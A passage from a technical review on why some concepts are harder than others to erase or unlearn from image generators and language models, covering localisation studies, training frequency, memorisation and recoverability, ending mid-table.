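Upman and colleagues call Bruce Lee a separable target and Melania Trump an entangled one. CARE lowered the CLIP score by 12.4 points for Lee and 7.9 for Trump, which agrees with the labels. But MACE lowered it more for Trump (9.1 points) than for Lee (5.7), and so did SPM (6.7 and 3.0). How easily a face can be erased therefore depends on the method as well as the face.

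The results for logos don't support the idea much either. Companies design logos to be distinctive, yet in *EMMA* all five methods removed a smaller share of logos than of painters' styles. That comparison is weak because logos have a low baseline rate, and it doesn't measure damage to similar concepts. Among objects, HOSE did best on the parachute, which has an unusual shape, but it also removed most English springers, which look much like other spaniels.

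A distinctive appearance probably helps detectors and viewers recognize a concept more than it helps an edit erase it. To test this properly, researchers would have to measure how much a target concept shares with its neighbours before erasing anything. Wang and colleagues' coefficient measures this, but they tried it only on objects, not on faces, styles or harmful content.

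## Visual form and location inside the model

Some researchers think a painter's style is harder to erase because it covers a whole picture, while a face or a fork takes up only part of it. A second idea is that a concept should be harder to erase if many of the network's layers carry it, because an edit may have to change all of them. The two ideas are easy to confuse because researchers use "localized" both for a concept that takes up part of a picture and for one carried by few layers.

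The benchmark results count against the first idea in its simplest form. Faces and objects both take up a small part of a picture, but faces are easy to erase, while objects are usually harder to erase than styles. Testing the second idea requires a way to find which layers carry a concept.

### Causal tracing

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted a technique called causal tracing, which other researchers had used to find facts in language models. To trace Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion, for example, they would do the following:

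1. Generate a picture from "a dog in the style of Van Gogh" and record the output of every layer at every denoising step.
2. Add random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh" and generate again, which produces a picture without the style.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the output of one layer with its recorded output at each step.
4. Check whether the style has come back. If it has, the layer counts as causal for that style.

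They then moved on to the next layer. The effect of restoring layer $a$ is the change in how well the picture matches the original caption $c$:

$$\text{effect}(a)=\big|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x_{restored}(a),c)-\text{CLIPScore}(x_{corrupted},c)\,\big|$$

People judged a small set of the pictures, and the team used their judgements to set the minimum score for a layer to count.

The team tested 70 layers of the image network for four attributes: style, object, action and colour. For each attribute, several layers could each restore the concept alone. These layers were most common in the final, upsampling part of the network. The first self-attention layer could restore only style, and a cross-attention layer in the middle could restore only action. Cross-attention otherwise mattered little, although it is the only part of the network that UCE edits.

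Editing one layer may not be enough to erase a concept if several layers can each restore it. But several layers could each restore all four attributes, so this doesn't explain why objects should be harder to erase than styles. The team compared which layers carry each attribute but didn't rank the attributes by how widely they are spread across layers.

In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first of the 12 self-attention layers was causal, and only at the last token of the subject's name. Basu, Zhao and colleagues used this finding to build Diff-QuickFix, an editing method that changes one matrix in that layer with a least-squares formula much like UCE's and takes under a second. When they applied the same edit to any of the other 11 layers, the model still drew the target. But the layer that worked was the same for styles, objects, colours and actions, so location within the text encoder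 can't explain the differences between them either.

### Newer models and a different test

Only some models have a single causal layer. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL or DeepFloyd, which use different text encoders. In the image networks, only about 5 per cent of SDXL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strong causal layer.

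LocoGen tests which cross-attention layers control a visual attribute. Most layers receive the normal prompt, "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but a few neighbouring layers receive "a house in the style of a painting". If Van Gogh's style disappears, those few layers control it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers controlled style and a different two controlled objects. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three controlled style and five controlled objects. Five people compared pictures made with and without the replacement prompt, and agreed in 93 per cent of cases that the attribute had changed.

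This can be consistent with the finding that cross-attention matters little, because the two methods test for different things. Causal tracing tests for a layer that is sufficient to restore a concept when the prompt no longer names it, while LocoGen tests for layers that must receive the name for the concept to appear. A style such as Van Gogh's could enter the image network through three layers and then affect dozens of others. Editing those three layers would stop the name from producing the style, but the rest of the network might still be able to generate it.

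Having only a few controlling layers didn't guarantee that an edit would block even the name. Editing only the layers that LocoGen had found lowered the CLIP score for styles less in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 than in version 1.5. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers depended on the prompt, and edits worked poorly.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, compared more kinds of concept in newer generators. They used each word's attention weight and value vector to measure how strongly the words for a concept changed the image in each block of the network. They then ranked the blocks by this measure, gave the top $K$ a neutral prompt ("a character" in place of "the Batman") and checked whether the concept still appeared in the image. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, famous places and celebrities faded quickly as $K$ rose, while animals persisted.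 The team concluded that knowledge of animals is spread across more blocks.

That fits the benchmark results for celebrities, but other comparisons fit less well. On a version of FLUX, ESD removed a much smaller share of superheroes than of art styles, although characters are among the most concentrated concepts in that model. In PixArt-α, another generator, Zarei and colleagues had to change the prompt in about 12 blocks to remove Van Gogh's style, compared with six to eight for Picasso's. Yet UCE erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 more easily than the average painter's. The models differ, so this isn't a strict test, but it doesn't suggest that widely spread styles are harder to erase.

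### Do styles have more parts than objects?

Two papers from 2026 give nearly opposite accounts of which concepts are complex. *Empty SPACE* describes styles and nudity as complex and objects and celebrities as simple. *Concept Acupuncturist* finds that nudity and Van Gogh's style involve few internal features, while churches and parachutes involve many.

The first account comes from an attempt to make UCE work on SDXL. The matrices that UCE edits have 19 million entries in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL, and UCE tends to make tiny changes to all of them. The new method, SPACE, adds a penalty to UCE's objective, here called $\mathcal L(W)$:

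$$\min_W\;\mathcal L(W)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|$$

The penalty pushes most entries of the matrix to exactly zero, so the edit makes larger changes to fewer of them. Running the same procedure without the penalty ($\lambda=0$) gave pictures close to UCE's, so the improvement depends on the penalty and not just on repeating the edit.

On SDXL, UCE lowered Van Gogh's CLIP score only from 33.8 to 33.6, while SPACE lowered it to 30.0. But SPACE also lowered Picasso's score from 34.1 to 27.9, although the model was supposed to keep his style. Part of its success with Van Gogh may therefore be damage to painting styles in general. For nudity, the number of explicit images from 142 prompts fell from 61 to 37 with UCE and to 16 with SPACE. However, the two methods had different instructions. SPACE redirected "nude woman" to "woman with clothes", while UCE kept its standard target, "nudity", because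 it did worse with the more specific wording.

The researchers often didn't need the penalty for celebrities and objects. They hypothesise that these affect a well-defined part of the picture, while a style affects all of it through many qualities, such as colour temperature, tone and brushwork. They add that nudity depends heavily on context. They didn't test this explanation, and their evidence for the simpler concepts is limited to example pictures for six celebrities, with no scores and no objects. They found the most zeros in the middle of the network for both Van Gogh and nudity, but didn't compare this with a face or an object. "Localized" in their hypothesis therefore refers to location in the picture rather than in the network.

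The second account relies on sparse autoencoders. A single neuron in an image network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at once. It learns to reconstruct the original activations from those active features. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person would recognise, such as a spire or a cartoon style.

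Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, used existing autoencoders for four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. They ran 50 prompts for each target concept $c$ and compared them with prompts that left the concept out. If $\mu_c[f]$ is the average activation of feature $f$ on the target prompts and $\mu_{\neg c}[f]$ its average on the others, the feature's relevance is

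$$S(f)=\frac{\mu_c[f]}{\sum_{f'}\mu_c[f']}-\frac{\mu_{\neg c}[f]}{\sum_{f'}\mu_{\neg c}[f']}$$

They chose the block with the most relevant single feature and counted every feature in it that scored at least a fifth as high as that one. This gave two features for nudity, two for Van Gogh, eight for a church and nine for a parachute. In ordinary SDXL, the counts for the same concepts were two, five, seven and nine. Suppressing one feature removed nudity from the example pictures, but suppressing any one of the top five features for "church" still left a church in the picture.

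Xiahou and colleagues speculate that a church has more features because it has several distinct parts, such as spires and walls, and that this makes it harder to forget. They also suggest that the autoencoders may have seen too few varied churches in training to form a single feature for them.

The counting method could also have produced some of the difference. The cut-off depends on the strongest feature, so one dominant feature raises it and lowers the count. For nudity and Van Gogh, each target prompt was paired with one that left out only the target, so most of the remaining content cancelled out. But the prompts for churches and parachutes weren't matched this way, so features for the surroundings, such as the sky behind a parachute, could have passed the cut-off. The team also counted features in only one block, so the count can't show whether a style involves features in other blocks.

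### Whether both accounts can be true

Both accounts can be accurate descriptions, because one is about the picture and the other about a list of features. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, found that most autoencoder features respond to one region, such as the food in a bowl, but some respond almost evenly across the whole image. They hypothesise that these image-wide features represent style, setting or mood. One such feature could change every part of a picture, while a church that fills one corner could need eight features. The paper also reports image-wide features in every block and at every step studied, so a style might have only two features in one block and still be represented in much of the network.

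The accounts conflict, though, about which concepts should be harder to erase. SPACE's implies that styles and nudity should be harder than objects, and Xiahou and colleagues' implies the reverse. Xiahou and colleagues' own tests provide a check. The table shows the percentage removed on SDXL-Turbo when the model generates each image in four steps. Their method, ConceptACP, uses the autoencoder to calculate what a block should output without the target, then trains the block to produce that output. ConceptPrune switches off neurons, and SAEUron suppresses autoencoder features while the model generates.

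| | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features counted | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| ConceptACP | 97 | 59 | 70 | 45 |
| ConceptPrune | 67 | 63 | 21 | 20 |
| UCE | 21 | 49 | 6 | 35 |
| SAEUron | 15 | 23 | 19 | 16 |
| ESD | 15 | −7 | 3 | 82 |

Only ConceptPrune's results closely match the feature counts. ConceptACP removed more of the church than of Van Gogh, and ESD removed most of the parachutes and almost nothing else. ESD's high parachute score is misleading because its pictures became dense, abstract and cartoonish. The ordering also changes with the model. In ordinary SDXL, where the parachute again has nine features, ConceptACP left no detectable parachutes.

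The area a concept covers in the image doesn't predict these results either. Van Gogh's style covers the whole image, yet UCE and ConceptPrune removed a larger share of it than of either object. Objects cover less of the image, but Wei and colleagues found that removing prominent ones with HOSE sometimes left blurred or distorted textures nearby. They attribute this to features that the object shares with its surroundings, which is a problem of entanglement rather than size.

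### Easy and hard facts in a language model

In language models, researchers can make a finer comparison by looking for differences between individual facts. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this with circuits, which are the sets of connections between a model's components that matter most for one prediction. To find a circuit, researchers estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried a different signal, and keep the connections with the largest effects.

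The Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD) score compares a sample's circuit with two reference circuits, one for samples that are easy to unlearn and one for samples that are hard. To choose these samples, the researchers ran trial unlearning and looked for a small group that the model forgot most readily and another that it still predicted well afterwards. They repeated the trials five times and kept the samples that appeared every time. They then traced a circuit for each group in the original model.

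To score a new sample, they trace its circuit in the original model, write it as a list of ones and zeros (one for each connection present) and measure its similarity to the easy circuit, $s_E$, and to the hard one, $s_H$. The score is

$$\text{CUD}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

The score runs from zero, when a sample's circuit matches the easy reference circuit, to one, when it matches the hard one. A sample with a similarity of $s_E=0.8$ to the easy circuit and $s_H=0.6$ to the hard one scores $0.2/(0.2+0.4)=0.33$, which is nearer the easy end. A new sample can be scored without unlearning it, but the reference circuits depend on earlier unlearning runs. Building these circuits took about an hour when the forget set was 10 per cent of the data.

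The main test used TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious authors. Cheng and colleagues used the score to pick an easy and a hard forget set, then ran four unlearning methods on each with unchanged settings. The table shows unlearning efficacy, which is higher when the model's answers overlap less with the answers it should forget.

| Method | Hard set | Default set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
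| GradDiff | 33.2 | 43.4 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 35.7 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 47.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 57.9 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Average | 43.7 | 57.8 | 61.1 |

Every method did worse on the hard set, by 14.1 points on average. Results on the easy set were only 3.3 points better than on the default set, so the score is much better for finding hard samples than easy ones. The choice of method also matters a lot, since UNDIAL did better on the hard set than GradDiff did on the easy one. In a second test, on film recommendation models, efficacy was about 20 points lower on the hard set than on the default set.

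Cheng and colleagues also give only a single starting score for the model, 22.0, rather than separate scores for the easy and hard sets. If the model already did better on the hard set, some of the gap existed before unlearning.

Text length doesn't explain the CUD scores, since its correlation with them was −0.02. CUD also had a negative correlation (−0.27) with Memory Removal Difficulty, an earlier measure that counts a sample as hard to forget if small random changes to the weights barely affect its probability. Samples that are hard by one measure therefore tend slightly to be easy by the other, so the two can't both be good measures of difficulty in general.

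Cheng and colleagues also found that easy samples relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, while hard samples relied more on connections close to the output. The connection from feed-forward layer 2 to layer 6, for instance, appeared in 47 per cent of easy circuits and 23 per cent of hard ones. The one from layer 6 to layer 12 appeared in 13 per cent of easy circuits and 31 per cent of hard ones. Easy circuits also shared a small number of connections more often, while hard circuits varied more.

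The team describe the hard samples' pathways as both later and longer, but the evidence for "later" is better. Their list contains single connections, and although those typical of hard samples tend to skip more layers, this doesn't measure the length of a whole route from input to output. Every connection on the list also occurs in both groups, so the groups differ only in how often each one occurs.

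### Cause or accompaniment

The circuit study shows that the location of a fact's circuit in the model correlates with how hard the fact is to erase. Cheng and colleagues write that the circuits explain the gap between easy and hard samples, but they did not test whether moving a fact from late layers to early ones made it easier to forget. Something else about a fact, such as how firmly the model had memorised it, could affect both its circuit and how hard it is to erase.

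An experiment of that kind needs knowledge whose location is certain, which tools for finding knowledge can't provide. If two tools locate a fact in different places, there is no independent way to tell which is right. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing the location first. They taught personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities, to language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5 per cent of the trainable weights, picked at random. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the trainable weights.

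The team then tested unlearning on three of the groups. Existing methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details could resurface. When the team confined a simple gradient method to the right weights, it erased the details thoroughly and made them hard to recover.

This is causal evidence that the location of an edit matters, as the text-encoder edits had already suggested for images. It doesn't show that widely scattered knowledge is harder to erase, because the details in *LACUNA* lay in random weights across most of the network and a simple method could still remove them once it had the right list of weights. Knowing where knowledge is stored may matter more than whether it is all in one place. The groups to forget and the groups to keep also had separate weights, which makes the task easier than erasing a dog while keeping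 a wolf.

Without such a list, finding the right weights is much less reliable. Boglioni and colleagues cite experiments by Hase and colleagues (2023) and Lee and colleagues (2025) in which an edit's success did not depend on targeting the weights that a localisation tool had picked out. Even if a tool locates a concept in three layers, the concept may therefore be no easier to remove.

The effect of location is also hard to separate from that of entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues treat the two as distinct explanations, but their biology experiment changed both at once. A cleaner test would be to train several models on the same data, storing one subject in few weights in some models and in many in others, while keeping its overlap with other subjects constant. None of these studies, on text or images, ran such a test.

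## Frequency in the training data

A fact may be hard to unlearn simply because it appeared often in the training data, regardless of where the network stores it. Krishnan and colleagues expected frequent facts to be harder to unlearn because the model's "belief" in them is stronger. They tested this first with invented people and then with real facts.

### Invented people

The team used templates to write biographies of 10,000 people, each with a random birthday, birth city, university, employer and other details, along with 60,000 questions and answers about them. A sixth of the people, the frequent group, had ten times as many biographies as anyone else, with the same facts in different wordings. Another sixth, the rare group, had the normal number. The team then trained four small language models from scratch, with 20 to 210 million parameters. The training data included biographies from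 every group but no questions about the frequent or rare people, so the models had to learn those answers from the biographies.

By the end of training, the models scored about 80 per cent on questions about each group. The team then made the models unlearn one detail, such as the employer, by training on the questions about one of the groups. Gradient ascent pushed the smallest model's score on those questions below 20 per cent for either group. But when the team gave the model the opening of a biography to complete, the version that had unlearned the detail for the frequent group still scored about 20 points higher than the one that had unlearned it for the rare group.

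SimNPO and the larger models gave similar results. Refusal training was the exception, as it hardly affected biography completion in either group. The team think the models just memorised "I don't know", a phrase they had never seen before, so frequency made no difference.

The larger models kept more of the biographies even as they stopped answering the questions. This widening gap is between two tests of the same fact, not between frequent and rare people. A larger model can therefore seem to have forgotten more than a smaller one when it has forgotten less.

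Because the team assigned the details at random, this is good causal evidence that more exposure makes a fact harder to remove. However, the people who appeared more often also had biographies in more wordings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of variety. Each biography also contained several facts, and the team erased only one at a time. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) suggests that erasing one fact from aShared passage is harder. When target and retained facts shared a passage in its training text, most combinations of method and wording removed both at about the same rate.

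### Real facts

For the second test, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a language model whose training text is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They then compared frequent and rare facts in three sets. These are the median counts:

| Kind of fact | Rare group | Frequent group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
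| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| General facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

The frequent group's median is always more than 100 times the rare group's, although individual facts can be closer. The most common "rare" capital, Oranjestad, appears with its country, Aruba, 44,341 times, and the least common "frequent" capital appears with its country about 640,000 times.

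After unlearning, the team reworded the questions and asked them again. They also showed the model each question with its answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". When unlearning did equal damage to the model's other abilities, the model kept more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. In some cases it stopped giving the answers to questions about frequent facts but still scored above 99 per cent on the true-or-false test. That test is a little too easy, because the pairs all seem to have been correct, so a model that tended to answer "True" would pass. But that tendency can't explain why the model scored lower on the rare facts.

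For the capitals, even refusal training removed rare facts more easily than common ones, so the exception in the small models may not apply to larger ones. The results for books were less consistent. After refusal training, for instance, the team report a difference only in the true-or-false test. Books also had the smallest difference in frequency.

The real facts differ in more than frequency. China is connected to far more of what a model knows than Aruba is, so entanglement could explain some of the difference in how hard they are to unlearn. The labels "frequent" and "rare" also apply only within each set. Aruba and Oranjestad are labeled rare, but they appear together more often than *The Lorax* and Dr. Seuss (17,507 times), a frequent pair in the books set. The experiment shows that among facts of the same kind, more frequent ones are harder to unlearn, but it doesn't give a count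 above which a fact becomes hard to unlearn.

### Memorised examples

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. They studied image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them, and concluded that the examples a model has memorised most are the hardest to unlearn. These tend to be rare and atypical, such as blurred or mislabelled photographs.

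Their memorisation score measures how much a model's prediction for an example depends on having trained on it. For picture $i$ with label $y_i$,

$$\text{mem}(i)=P[\text{model trained on everything predicts }y_i]-P[\text{model trained without }i\text{ predicts }y_i]$$

An ordinary photograph of a horse scores near zero because a model can recognise it after training on other horses. If the photograph is mislabelled "frog", it scores near one because a model will predict that label only if it has trained on that picture.

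The researchers made three forget sets of 3,000 pictures, with the lowest scores, the highest scores and scores closest to 0.5. The goal was to match a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Let $d_F$, $d_R$ and $d_T$ be the absolute differences in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget set, the retain set and a separate test set. Their "tug-of-war" score is

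$$\text{ToW}=(1-d_F)(1-d_R)(1-d_T)$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table shows each model's score on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the percentage of the forget set it still labelled correctly. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone. NegGrad+ adds gradient ascent on the forget set, and SCRUB trains a copy to imitate the original model only on the retain set. SalUn trains the model on random labels for the forget set.

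| | ToW, least memorised | ToW, most memorised | Still correct, least memorised | Still correct, most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.7 | 23.4 |
| Original model | 0.99 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.76 | 99.2 | 45.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.97 | 0.66 | 98.3 | 48.4 |
| SCRUB | 0.99 | 0.78 | 99.9 | 44.2 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.89 | 81.3 | 32.3 |

Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.99 on the least memorised pictures, since the retrained model also labels nearly all of them correctly, but 0.23 on the most memorised. SalUn scores higher on the most memorised pictures than on the least memorised, because it makes the model mislabel ordinary pictures that a retrained model would label correctly. This reversal doesn't appear on CIFAR-100, where SalUn scores 0.96 on the least memorised pictures and 0.54 on the most memorised.

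Zhao and colleagues used these differences to improve unlearning. They split a mixed forget set by memorisation score and treated each part separately, which raised the score for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 from 0.85 to 0.94. The best combination, which left the least memorised third alone, scored 0.97. Tang and Khanna (2025) also ranked forget sets by memorisation in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*. Their method, which deliberately overfits part of the model to the forget set, had its clearest advantage on highly memorised examples.

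The 2024 study also tested entanglement. Write $V_R$ and $V_F$ for the average squared distance of the retain and forget examples from the centre of their own set, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ for those centres, and $\mu$ for the centre of all the data. The entanglement score is

$$\text{ES}=\frac{V_R+V_F}{\tfrac12\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_F-\mu\|^2\right)}$$

A higher score means more entanglement, as with the language-model score described earlier. On CIFAR-10, every method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one. SCRUB fell only from 0.94 to 0.92, but SalUn fell from 0.78 to 0.62. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when SalUn gives a forgotten picture a wrong label, retained pictures with similar embeddings get the wrong label too.

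But the score for doing nothing also fell, from 0.94 to 0.76, so the sets must have differed in something besides entanglement. The average memorisation score rose from 0.08 in the least entangled set to 0.39 in the most entangled one, which could explain part of the difficulty. The experiment described earlier, which varied entanglement by training different language models, is better evidence because it used the same forget set throughout.

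### Why the two findings are compatible

The studies appear to disagree mainly because they measure success differently. Krishnan and colleagues measured how much of the target the model retained. Applying that measure to the classifiers reverses the order of difficulty. After fine-tuning, the model still labelled 99 per cent of the least memorised pictures correctly, compared with 46 per cent of the most memorised. Typical examples are therefore easy to unlearn if the aim is to match a retrained model, but very hard if the aim is to stop the model recognising them.

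The right aim depends on why someone wants to unlearn. If a user asks a company to delete one ordinary holiday photograph, leaving the model unchanged may be acceptable, because the photograph hardly affected it. A developer who wants a model to stop drawing guns can't leave it unchanged when unlearning a typical picture of a gun.

Memorisation in this sense also tends to fall as frequency rises. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applied a similar score to about two million texts. Among the 38,000 that had at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. If a text has many copies, removing one makes little difference, because the model still learns from the others. Other researchers call a text memorised when the model can reproduce it, and that kind of memorisation rises with duplication. Bărbulescu and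 Triantafillou (2024) found that text memorised in this second sense is also harder to unlearn.

The unit of forgetting also matters. Zhao and colleagues score memorisation one picture at a time, whereas Krishnan and colleagues unlearn a fact that may appear in many texts. If we applied the memorisation score to whole facts, an invented person's employer should score high whether the fact was frequent or rare, because a model trained on none of that person's biographies could only guess the employer. Yet the frequent facts were harder to unlearn, so frequency can matter even when this kind of memorisation is about equal.

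The kind of model seems less important. Zhao and colleagues' results reverse depending on how success is measured, and the negative correlation with duplication comes from language models. However, neither study varied frequency and memorisation separately in the same model.

### Knowledge from pretraining and from fine-tuning

Many unlearning benchmarks use facts about invented people instead of real ones. Their designers fine-tune an already trained model on these facts and then try to remove them. This lets the designers control what the model has learned, but knowledge added this way may be unusually easy to remove.

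*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning knowledge from pretraining with unlearning knowledge from fine-tuning in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Unlearning worked to some degree for both. But unlearning fine-tuned knowledge lowered the model's accuracy on a general benchmark by at most about 10 per cent, while unlearning pretrained knowledge lowered it by over 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that it is difficult to remove only one person because the model learns during pretraining how that person relates to many other things.

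Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, made a closer comparison by pairing real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones. They fine-tuned two models on the invented ones, then unlearned each group using NPO, a method related to SimNPO, with the same settings. The invented knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the real knowledge faded much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged the results of eight methods, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others badly damaged the model.

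They also give a mathematical argument for the difference. Suppose a developer needs to lower the model's score on the target by $\gamma$. If that score can change by at most $K$ for each unit of distance the weights move, the weights must move at least $\gamma/K$. Now assume that moving them a distance $r$ lowers the score on retained concepts by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}r^2-\varepsilon_0r$. Here $\mu$ sets how fast the damage grows, and $\varepsilon_0$ allows for small changes that happen to help. Putting in the minimum distance gives

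$$\text{retention cost}\ge\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

This is above zero when $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/2K$. For fine-tuned knowledge there is a free solution, which is to return to the weights from before fine-tuning.

The proof assumes that every sufficiently large change to the weights harms retained concepts, which is much of what it is meant to show. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The result explains how entanglement could make pretrained knowledge hard to remove without harming retained concepts, but it doesn't establish that entanglement is the cause. Real landmarks also differ from invented ones in how often and how recently they appeared in training. The team used small add-on modules both to teach the invented facts and to unlearn them, and training all the weights might give a different gap.

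None of the nine methods tested removed real knowledge cleanly. GADiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained concepts, ranked first on LLaVA. It cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the targets from 75 to 4 per cent, but also cut accuracy on retained concepts from 72 to 48 per cent. RMU did much less damage to retained concepts in the other model, Qwen3-VL, which could no longer identify the targets in pictures but still answered 84 per cent of the multiple-choice text questions about them correctly.

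Chew and colleagues warn that benchmarks built on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is. Six of the eight earlier benchmarks they list use knowledge added by fine-tuning, and five of those six use invented targets. The warning also applies to the results on TOFU's fictitious authors, including those from the test of easy and hard circuits. It applies less to Krishnan and colleagues' experiment with biographies, because its models learned about the invented people during their original training.

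Training frequency may also affect the comparison of styles and objects in *UnlearnCanvas*, because the model could already generate objects such as dogs before fine-tuning but had to learn the filters used as styles. There were also three times as many styles as kinds of object, so each object appeared about three times as often as each style during fine-tuning, if the objects had equal numbers of photographs. Both differences could have made the styles easier to erase. They can't be the whole explanation, since styles were also usually easier to erase than objects in models that had learned both in pretraining.

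### How many pictures a model needs

For image models, the closest research on frequency is about learning concepts rather than erasing them. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin et al., 2024) estimates the "imitation threshold", the number of training images a model needs before it can recognisably reproduce a person's face or an artist's style.

The ideal experiment would train many models with different numbers of pictures of the same person. By the team's estimate, this would cost about $10 million for one concept with 100,000 pictures. They instead compared different people who already appeared different numbers of times in the training data of Stable Diffusion:

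1. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical artists and 400 modern artists, from the obscure to the very famous.
2. For each name, they found the training images whose captions mentioned it and used a recognition model to check whether the person or style was really there. On average it was there in only 60 per cent of them.
3. They generated 1,000 images per name and measured how closely these resembled the real ones.
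4. They sorted the names by number of training images and used a statistical test to find the first point at which the average similarity jumped.

These are the thresholds, in numbers of images:

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

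The team also asked 15 people to rate generated pictures of 40 celebrities. Their judgements matched the celebrity's position above or below the threshold in 82.5 per cent of cases. For styles, an art expert's judgements matched in 95 per cent of cases.

The method assumes that people in the same group are interchangeable, so that a celebrity with 300 pictures shows what would happen if another celebrity had 300. It also assumes that the model learns equally well from every picture, which isn't always true. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images, but the model draws her poorly, perhaps because she is alone in only six of them. Politicians have about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may explain their lower threshold. Counts can also be wrong when a name has more than one spelling. Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception because the model drew her well from just 172 images,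 but the team then found another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie".

A concept below the threshold needs little erasing because the model can't reproduce it well. But we can't infer from the threshold whether a concept with 100,000 images is harder to erase than one with 1,000.

### Whether frequent images are harder to erase

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether more frequent concepts are harder to erase, by comparing how often image concepts appear in the training data with the share that an edit removes. Fuchi and Takagi attributed the trouble with bananas to frequency but didn't count it. A full count would be impossible because the training data of the text encoder they edited isn't public. A partial test should be fairly easy. Verma and colleagues have already estimated the counts for 800 well-known and obscure people, so someone could erase a sample of those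 above the threshold and see whether the most frequent are the hardest to erase.

There is only indirect evidence on whether concepts that appear more often in the training data are harder to erase. Some of it fits this explanation. Objects are usually harder to erase than celebrities, and "dog" must appear in far more captions than any actor's name.

Frequency alone can't explain why some concepts are harder to erase than others. The celebrities in the benchmarks must be well represented in the training data, since the unedited models can draw them, yet they were among the easiest targets to erase. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* reports that all the methods it compared except CA could effectively remove 50 celebrities from one model. Van Gogh has about 213,000 images in the training data, but UCE erased his style more completely than the average painter's.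 Explicit and violent pictures are presumably much rarer than pictures of dogs and cars, yet several methods remove a smaller share of them.

Frequency could still matter in a way that the image benchmarks miss. In the biography experiment, the models stopped answering direct questions about both frequently and rarely mentioned people, and the two groups differed only when the models had to complete a biography. A prompt that names a celebrity is much like a direct question. If image models behave the same way, a very famous face and a less famous one could both disappear when prompted by name, but the more famous one would be easier to recover by other means.

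## Which erased concepts come back

Recoverability is how easily an erased concept returns through other wording, visual context or further training. It can be high even when the model rarely generates the concept after erasure. Famous faces, for example, are among the easiest concepts to erase, but with most methods they return after a little training on other faces.

### Avoiding a concept and losing it

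In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues describe two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing a church. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts how the prompt steers the image, so the word "church" produces something else, although the model could still draw a church. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to generate churches whatever the prompt. The prompt still steers the image towards a church, but the model produces something similar instead.

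They tested seven methods on ten objects and the styles of three painters. This report has already mentioned six of the methods, including gradient ascent, which is applied here to pictures. The seventh, task vectors, trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

The team used four types of probe: searching for inputs that still produce the target, giving the model visual context, adding randomness during generation, and tracking what the model drew as the edit grew stronger. The table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier found the erased object. For "unfinished image", the edited model had to complete a picture after the unedited model had done the first 5 of 50 steps.

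| Method | Named prompt | Embedding search | Prompt search | Unfinished image | Added randomness | Unrelated concepts kept |
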